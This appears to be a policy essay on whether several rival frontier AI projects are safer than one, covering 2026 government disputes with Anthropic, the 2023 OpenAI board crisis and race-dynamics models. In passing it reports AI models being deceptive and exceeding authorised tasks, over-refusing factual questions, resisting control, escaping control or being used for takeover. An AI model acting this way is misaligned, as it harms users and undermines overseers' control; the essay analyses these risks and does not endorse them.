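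On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI and Google were the frontier projects among them. The others were Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and a smaller developer, Reflection. By signing, Google and Amazon helped to replace Anthropic, even though both own large stakes in it.

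The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed avoiding "AI vendor lock" as one aim. In a television interview quoted by DefenseScoop, Michael said more bluntly that it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and that the department had learned that its one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". The government thus had its own reason to want several AI suppliers, which was to prevent any single company from effectively refusing it.

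#### What the courts protected

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. A California district court issued an injunction against the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But Lin (2026) wrote in the injunction that the department did not have to use Claude and could move to other AI providers. Winning could let Anthropic refuse without being punished, but it would not stop the military from getting the same thing elsewhere.

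The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government on the other law, a 2018 procurement security act. On 25 September, it upheld Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain by two votes to one, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority held that a supplier's motives don't matter. Even if Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, it shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and the military could not keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

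That reasoning affects every AI supplier, since all developers shape their models through training. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. When Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, it similarly argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree. If the ruling stands, one official will be able to threaten several otherwise independent companies with the label.

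#### Did rivalry protect the refusal or defeat it?

Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the government, because the government could turn to rival companies. Hegseth cited the other vendors when he delivered his ultimatum, and nine weeks after the deadline the department had eight willing suppliers. Anthropic's head start in classified systems delayed its replacement somewhat. Defence officials had admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and the government gave itself six months to do it. But the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

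Competitors offered Anthropic some support. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain label and asked that the same contract terms be available to every AI company. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But OpenAI did not hold back its own agreement until the government lifted the label. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were also poor. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

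Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one will refuse a government demand, but less likely that all of them will. If four companies each have an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 94%, while the chance that all four do is about 6%. More companies therefore help if a public refusal is enough to alert courts, journalists and voters. But they make it harder to keep a capability from the government, because any one of them can supply it.

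Anthropic's refusal alerted people by creating a public record of what the department had asked for, and it gave critics something to compare OpenAI's contract with. OpenAI changed the contract on 2 March after a weekend of such criticism, so the comparison may have improved the terms, though OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. If a sole supplier had quietly accepted "all lawful uses", the public might have had nothing to compare.

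It is less clear whether a sole supplier that wanted to refuse would have done better. Hegseth could not have threatened to buy elsewhere, so the company would have had more bargaining power, but he would also have had a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act. He did not use it against Anthropic, perhaps because he had alternatives, but nothing in the record establishes that. The government's later behaviour suggests that scarcity gives a company some leverage. In April, weeks after denouncing Anthropic as a security risk, officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

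### The withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. In October Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

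Having several companies did not prevent the government from doing this. It gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, and it got at least part of what it wanted from both. A company that has seen officials take a competitor's models off the market has good reason to agree to a request. It may also gain customers from the competitor's absence, which gives it less reason to object.

Having several companies probably did help customers, who could use other developers' models while Anthropic's were unavailable. This made the withdrawal less harmful, but also easier for the government to order. If there had been only one frontier project, the same order would have removed the best models from public use, and if officials had kept access, the government would have had a capability that nobody else could buy. Having several projects guarded against that outcome but did not limit the government's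 power over any particular company. Chinese developers add some further protection, because the Commerce Department cannot order them to withdraw a model from the world market.

The orders were not necessarily an abuse of power, since a government that delays a dangerous model may be doing what a good regulator should. But outsiders need to know the reasons for the orders to judge them, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

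### The joint statement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and state secrets, and told the government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

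Two competitors with the same problem were able to answer the government together. That would make it harder for an agency to single out one of them as unreasonable, and neither had to fear that the other would win favour by giving in first. This is an inference from the form of their answer, and their private discussions with the agency could have gone quite differently.

The statement also shows how hard it is to tell responsible coordination from collusion. Two rivals agreed to withhold a powerful capability from the public, and they had good reason, since publishing the details could help criminals and foreign spies. But companies that wanted to keep a dangerous advantage for themselves could make the same announcement, and outsiders would need to examine the findings to tell the difference.

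### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

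Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and both published useful criticism. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less helpful. The companies were competing for the same customers at the time, so rivalry does not rule out this kind of examination.

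However, the exercise was a weak test for secret loyalties. The companies questioned each other's finished models but did not inspect the training data, code or weights. Participation was also voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined. Their goodwill had limits too, and the same month Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, though it was free to decide otherwise.

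### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

The oldest case concerns power inside a company. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

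The board gave way within five days. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft's offer contributed by making the employees' threat to leave believable. Many employees also had other reasons to want Altman back, since they admired him and stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. The board had the legal authority to hold out, but it would have risked losing nearly everyone who worked at OpenAI.

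This is good evidence that an outside offer gives staff power over their employer, but much weaker evidence that such power makes a company safer. The staff used it to restore a chief executive whom the board, which was meant to restrain him, had removed. Competition for researchers either defeated an internal check or corrected a serious mistake, depending on whether one trusts the board's judgement or the staff's. Microsoft was also an odd alternative employer, because it already supplied OpenAI's computing capacity and had a claim on its profits.

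The crisis could also have reduced the number of frontier projects. Reuters reported at the time that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, but for a few days his answer largely determined whether two of the leading American projects stayed separate.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Rivals can also put pressure on one another in public. On 25 November 2026, six days after Anthropic's initial public offering, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will and said AI should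 remain subject to democratic processes, but Axios stood by its report.

The exchange put the heads of competing companies on record in favour of human control, and each now has an incentive to notice if another departs from that position. But nobody disclosed any misconduct. Altman and Wang had an obvious commercial interest in making a competitor look reckless, and a public promise is easy to make while no company's AI is yet in a position to govern anything. At most, such arguments can make the promise harder to break later.

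### How far these cases bear on a seizure of power

None of these episodes involved an attempt to seize power. The government and the companies fought over contracts, product releases and research, mostly in public. Courts heard Anthropic's claims, and employees could resign and find work. Someone planning a coup would try to avoid that publicity and might already control the officials who enforce court orders.

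Competitors accepted military terms that Anthropic refused, but this doesn't establish that they would also supply AI for an unlawful takeover. They might well refuse, since each agreement was for lawful use and their staff would have far stronger reasons to resist a takeover. However, a leader attempting a coup could claim that his orders were lawful, and could threaten the companies with much worse than a lost contract.

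The cases are even weaker evidence of whether rivals could restrain a company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's, because no company had such a lead. OpenAI could test Claude with the methods it already had, and the military could replace Claude within months, because several developers had models of roughly similar ability.

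## Does having more competitors make the race more dangerous?

A frontier project has a limited number of chips and researchers, and any it uses to test a model or fix its faults aren't available for making the next model more capable. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers want reliable models, but past a certain point extra caution slows the project down. Without competitors, the project would lose only time by being careful, but with them it might also lose the lead to a less careful project.

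Misalignment makes an AI race worse than an ordinary commercial race, because an AI that escaped one company's control might harm its competitors as much as the company itself. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the danger. Adding competitors could make companies more inclined to rush, because each would have more rivals to fear and be responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such races, and in most of them, adding competitors raises the risk.

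### More teams, less caution

The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report published as a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

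Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount that doesn't depend on how many teams there are. But the cut only hurts the team if it would have won anyway, which happens less often in a larger field. Balancing the gain against the cost gives:

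s = µ / (en)

When µ is less than en, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. Otherwise, the teams choose complete safety.

More knowledge about capabilities can also raise the risk. The table uses the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, so teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With three teams | With five teams |
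|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut its precautions when the runner-up is close. This complicates the case for keeping several projects, because rivals that examine one another's models also learn who is ahead and by how much.

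Even in this model, adding teams can reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. But Armstrong and colleagues regarded such cases as unusual and suggested encouraging teams to merge.

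The result about information rests on the strong assumptions that the slightest advantage guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxed both and found that learning about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors who discover that they are far apart tend to compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners. An early draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when small advantages nearly always decided the race. It also found that the race became more dangerous when the loser's precautions mattered more to everyone's safety, partly because losers tend to be the ones who cut corners.

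What rivals know about each other also affects the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Either firm can permanently stop development at any time and keep earning from the technology it already has. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each learns this only after a long delay, both may continue until the disaster happens. Information about whether a rival has stopped may therefore help to end a race, even though information about the rival's strength may speed it up. Even with perfect information, the two firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

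### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

The teams in the 2013 model choose how careful to be without having to divide a budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays success. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some spending from safety to speed.

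Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing capacity. A single firm might use 50 for speed and 50 for safety. Four firms with 25 units each, worried about one another, might each use 20 for speed and 5 for safety. The industry's total capacity would be the same, but 80 units would go to speed and only 20 to safety.

Their most striking result is that firms still race when there are so many of them that each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. With fewer firms than this critical number, each can expect to benefit if someone achieves AGI. Firms race even above that number because each would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda said that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

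Suppose a successful AI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while in a catastrophe every firm loses 100. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, building the AI has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. But a firm that stands aside while a rival builds it has an expected value of −60. Each firm would therefore rather build the AI than let a rival do it, even though all of them would be better off if nobody built it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region" in a separate model, where competition makes firms invest as fast as possible despite expecting a loss. The paper suggests that well-designed legal liability could deter them.

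More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Below it, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work without falling behind. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A government that limited every company's chips could therefore reduce safety in a small industry and improve it in a crowded one. The government would find it hard to tell which case applied, because the critical number depends on how large the prize and the danger really are.

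The effect of adding a competitor also depends on how it behaves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could sometimes improve the outcome, partly by making private competitors behave more carefully. This exception to the general pattern helps the case for pluralism, since an additional project may reduce the pressure on the others if it would not cut corners to win. A project that would cut corners adds to that pressure.

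### What would persuade a project to wait a month?

Gan (2026) tries to quantify these pressures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts. Each project puts 5% of its computing capacity into safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower project knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any project destroys what all of them stood to gain.

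Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, for example, means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay would lower this total. A project accepts another month's delay only if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of projects, and r is the discount rate, the share of its value that a payoff loses if it arrives a month later. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps in the contest for commercial leadership, and π is the prize for winning that contest as a share of the industry's total value after a safe takeoff. If the prize is worth Π, and each project also keeps a business worth B whether it wins or loses, then π = Π / (Π + NB).

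The formula comes from comparing what a project gains and loses by arriving a month sooner. It gains r from the earlier payoff and κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance at the prize. Its haste affects only its own 1/N share of the industry's danger, so the project compares V/N with its gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives the formula.

For three projects, Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075, or 7.5%, and a prize equal to half of the industry's value. With that κ, a project one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. The three projects' threshold has three parts:

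- 0.25% a month for the earlier payoff;
- 0.50% because each project counts only a third of the danger its speed adds;
- 7.5% for the contest, which is 7.5% × 2 × 0.5.

The total is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule limiting every project's speed of development, the threshold would be only 0.25%. The projects would all speed up or slow down together, so none could gain on another by hurrying, and they would take the whole danger into account.

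| Arrangement | Threshold for accepting a month's delay | Computing capacity used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing projects | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing projects | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing projects | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five racing projects | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

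Four and five projects get the same result because in both cases the projects already use everything except the 5% set aside for safety. If N is 1, only r remains in the formula, so a single merged project would choose the same speed as several projects under a common rule. The model is therefore a reason to remove the contest, but not to prefer a merger over a rule that keeps the projects separate. The rule would have to bind everyone, since one project slowing down alone would get only about a quarter of the benefit.

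#### How much weight the figures can bear

These figures are illustrative, as Gan says. The 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18-month takeoff and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing projects would put half of their computing capacity into research, then chose the value of κ that would produce this result with three projects. The speed and danger of a three-project race are therefore inputs to the model, which Gan uses to estimate how much would change with fewer projects, more projects or a common rule.

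The estimate is sensitive to how dangerous takeoff is. If a three-project race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for AI catastrophe, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff. If that race's risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes the model fit the assumed behaviour. People who disagree about whether to reduce the number of projects may therefore be disagreeing about how likely misalignment is.

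A more basic limitation is that the model can estimate the harm extra competitors might do, but omits the danger they are supposed to guard against. Catastrophe in the model means that people lose control of AI or that it fails disastrously. If a company won the race with a well-behaved AI and then used it to take over the country, that would count as a success in the model.

#### If each project brings its own danger

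The main version of Gan's model assumes that the industry's total danger depends on how fast projects go, not on how many there are, so five projects would be no more dangerous than one at the same speed. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each project carries a fixed amount of danger of its own. A project then takes into account the same fraction of the danger it creates however many rivals it has, so adding rivals no longer makes it more careless in that way.

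With this change, the threshold for accepting a month's delay is 7.5% with two projects, peaks at about 8.3% with three, and falls back to 7.5% with five. Each project may slow down a little as the field grows, because its chance of winning the prize shrinks. But total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one project to five, because more projects could cause a catastrophe. Judging the whole industry only by how carefully each company behaves could therefore be misleading.

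#### If everyone published everything

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every project publishes its capability findings at once. All projects would then work from the same frontier, so research would not improve any project's chance at the prize. Each project's research would also advance everyone's AI, so each project would weigh the whole danger against its own gain. In the model, the projects voluntarily slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

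Publishing all findings immediately is appealing for pluralism because it would keep the projects evenly matched as well as slow. Real releases fall well short of this. A company that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, and one that withholds some findings still has something to race for. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can read the findings too, and what criminals or terrorists might do with published capabilities.

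### Do rivals also compete on safety?

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. Forethought gave three ways it might produce a "race to the top". Companies might scrutinise their competitors' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic did the first of these when they tested each other's models in 2025.

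OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that competition does not always override safety, because OpenAI gave up a release while Anthropic, Google and others were competing for its customers. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests for misalignment. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

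It is less clear that competition caused the decision. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and business customers might have left for a rival after a serious incident, so competition may have helped. But OpenAI may also have acted on principle or out of fear of regulators. The news came one day before the White House accord on AI safety. The public record doesn't show which of these motives led to the decision, and a sole developer with the same standards might have shelved the model more readily, since it would have had no customers to lose to a rival.

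The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Holding back one model doesn't necessarily slow the research that leads to the next, because a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

But there is also evidence that a company with a reputation for safety may still loosen its commitments, whatever its reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy its best-known promise, which was to pause the development or release of new models if its safety measures fell behind.

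Competition on safety probably works best for faults that customers can see. A bank will notice if an AI agent makes payments nobody approved. It is much less likely to notice that a model which behaves well in ordinary use would resist control if it became capable enough. Two companies could compete hard to make their models pleasant and reliable while neither did much about that problem. Independent testing could help by showing buyers hidden faults, if the tests can find them.

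Projects might also use safety improvements as a reason to go faster. Gan calculates that requiring every project to put 25% of its computing capacity into safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe with three projects from 75% to about 54%. But the projects also increase the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, because development is less dangerous and the prize is still there. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to about 4%.

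### How people behave when they fall behind

The models assume that projects respond to incentives in a calculated way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually play a similar game. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did.

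Each race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan for the end. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units but risked losing all their earnings in a setback. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

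The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. A separate measure of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in the choices of 338 participants was that people tended to follow their opponent. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had roughly 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

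The paper's evidence about falling behind, the subject of its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant by the usual test, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment gives only modest support to the reasonable expectation that a struggling company will take more risks.

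The experiment also did not test whether competition itself makes people less careful. Every participant had exactly one rival, so nobody played alone or against four others for comparison. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an escaped AI could hurt everyone. The experiment does suggest that one careless competitor can make others careless, even if they don't like taking risks. Having more projects makes it more likely that at least one will be careless.

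In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same kind of game in groups of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company would act. There is still no direct evidence on whether a fifth competitor makes the other four less careful.

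### Would merging Western projects calm the race with China?

A merger would end most racing among the Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. The project would also have rivals in China, and the overall effect depends on how both governments respond.

The main argument that a merger would calm the race is that it could widen the American lead. A country needs a large lead to slow down when AI becomes dangerous without being overtaken. Forethought points out that combining the computing capacity of all the Western companies could widen the lead by speeding up development. The United States might then be able to go more slowly later, when caution matters most.

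Merging the American projects might not increase their lead over China. A merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing ones. China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips. Even if the lead did grow, the government might find it politically difficult to announce a pause at the critical moment if it had justified the merger as the way to beat China.

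Merging several commercial rivals into two hostile blocs could leave the race as dangerous as before, or make it more dangerous. In the version of the 2013 racing model where nobody knows anyone's capability, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them, so four companies with an enmity of 0.5 would take the same precautions as two national projects with an enmity of 1. Enmity may well be higher between governments, because companies that compete for customers can usually tolerate losing, while governments that fear military defeat may think a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster.

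Gan's model covers only competition within one country. If it also applied to a Western and a Chinese project of similar strength, the chance of catastrophe would be about 53%, as in the model's two-project race. That is lower than the 75% for three projects but far higher than the 6% under a common rule. A much weaker Chinese project would put less pressure on the Western one, though it might take greater risks to catch up.

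China's response is the hardest part to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They fear that an all-out race could end in defeat, war or both countries losing control of their AI. War could start through miscalculation, because AI is harder to count than missiles and each side might overestimate its own strength. A government might also attack first if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon.

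In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If China is going to race whatever America does, a merger can't provoke it, and a bigger American lead looks attractive. If China is still undecided, a merger might provoke it to race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Chinese leaders would almost certainly understand that a merger on those terms was meant to win a race.

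Forethought's best guess was that merging the projects would probably intensify the race, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. It said this guess could be wrong, particularly if China lacked the chips to keep up. Much would depend on the terms of the merger. Belfield's plan, which shuts China out and restricts its chips, would give Beijing strong reasons to build a rival project. A merged project that accepted outside inspection and a limit on its speed would be less threatening, but separate companies could accept the same conditions.

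## Can rival projects slow down together and remain rivals?

Having several frontier projects would reduce safety much less if they could agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability research so that safety work can keep up. A shared rule on speed would remove most of the reason to race while leaving each project with its own owners, staff and models. But a project that slows down before such a rule exists loses ground to its rivals and reduces the danger only slightly.

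### What one project achieves by slowing down alone

Gan estimates how small that part is, using the model in which three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Suppose one company cuts the share of its computing capacity used for capability research from 50% to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set. The other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three followed the rule, it would fall to 6%, so the one company's cut achieves about 27% of the reduction the rule would.

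| Share of computing the restrained company uses for capability research | Share its two rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe if it slows alone | Chance if all three adopt its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

By the model's formulas, a company that stopped almost completely on its own would finish takeoff about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from a third to about 1%. A mild limit on every company would reduce the risk more than this. The best common rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months would lower the risk to 47%.

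Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise to keep to the coordinated speed would fail, because each company could gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed. That conclusion depends on the assumption that companies choose a speed once and keep it, but in reality a company can watch its rivals and respond if one breaks its word.

### When restraint can enforce itself

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. Its model has two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible). The safety threshold, which reflects both technical research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger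 may grow the further above it the firm goes.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firms are racing if both always go at full speed, and pacing if both advance along the safety threshold at speed g. Which of these can last depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is to the firms.

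| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The two cutoffs reflect what a firm loses by slowing. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses some growth but is also harmed less by its rival's growth, so its net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it loses the same growth but its rival's growth harms it as much as before, so its loss is (1 − g)α. When the danger exceeds this larger loss, a firm that is ahead does better by slowing for a while, whatever its rival does.

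In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so either racing or pacing could last. A firm with a small lead then has these prospects, measured per unit of its current profits:

- 0.345 if it keeps racing;
- 0.340 if it slows, its rival catches up and both then race;
- about 0.370, by the model's formulas, if it slows, its rival catches up and both then pace.

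Slowing is therefore worthwhile only if the firm expects its rival to stop at the threshold too. Between the two cutoffs, a firm that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it would still do better by racing. Public commitments could matter a good deal between the cutoffs because they change what each company expects the others to do. The firms can also back up the arrangement by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing.

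Below the lower cutoff, no promise or threat of this kind makes permanent pacing last. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so a risk that the public would find intolerable might still be too low to slow them down. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because it reduces the growth that firms give up. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that care more about the distant future are also more willing to pace.

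The timing of an agreement also matters. A leading firm that is already far above the safety threshold may race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to danger in the meantime. If companies put off an agreement until their systems are clearly dangerous, they may find that none of them still wants one.

The model's main weakness as a guide to policy is its threshold. Nobody can measure safety and capability on one scale, so two honest companies could disagree about whether they had passed the threshold, and each could regard the other's next AI model as a breach. The model also includes only two firms. With five, any one could break the arrangement, and the others would have to decide whether a breach by the weakest competitor justified ending it.

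### Why hidden models make restraint harder

A rival that judges a company's progress by its public releases has information that is months old. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. A firm that secretly races while its competitor paces gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. With a six-month delay and safety advancing at half of full speed, the firm would be three months of full-speed progress ahead before anyone noticed. Its competitor could then start racing but would not recover the lost ground.

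Suppose, using the numbers from the earlier example, that the firms start level and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever they are above the threshold. Honest pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival detects it at once, but its value rises towards 0.417 as detection takes longer. Beyond a certain delay, cheating is worth more than pacing and the arrangement collapses. If the hazard is high enough, firms can keep pacing however long the delay, but if it is low enough, they can't do so even with a very short one.

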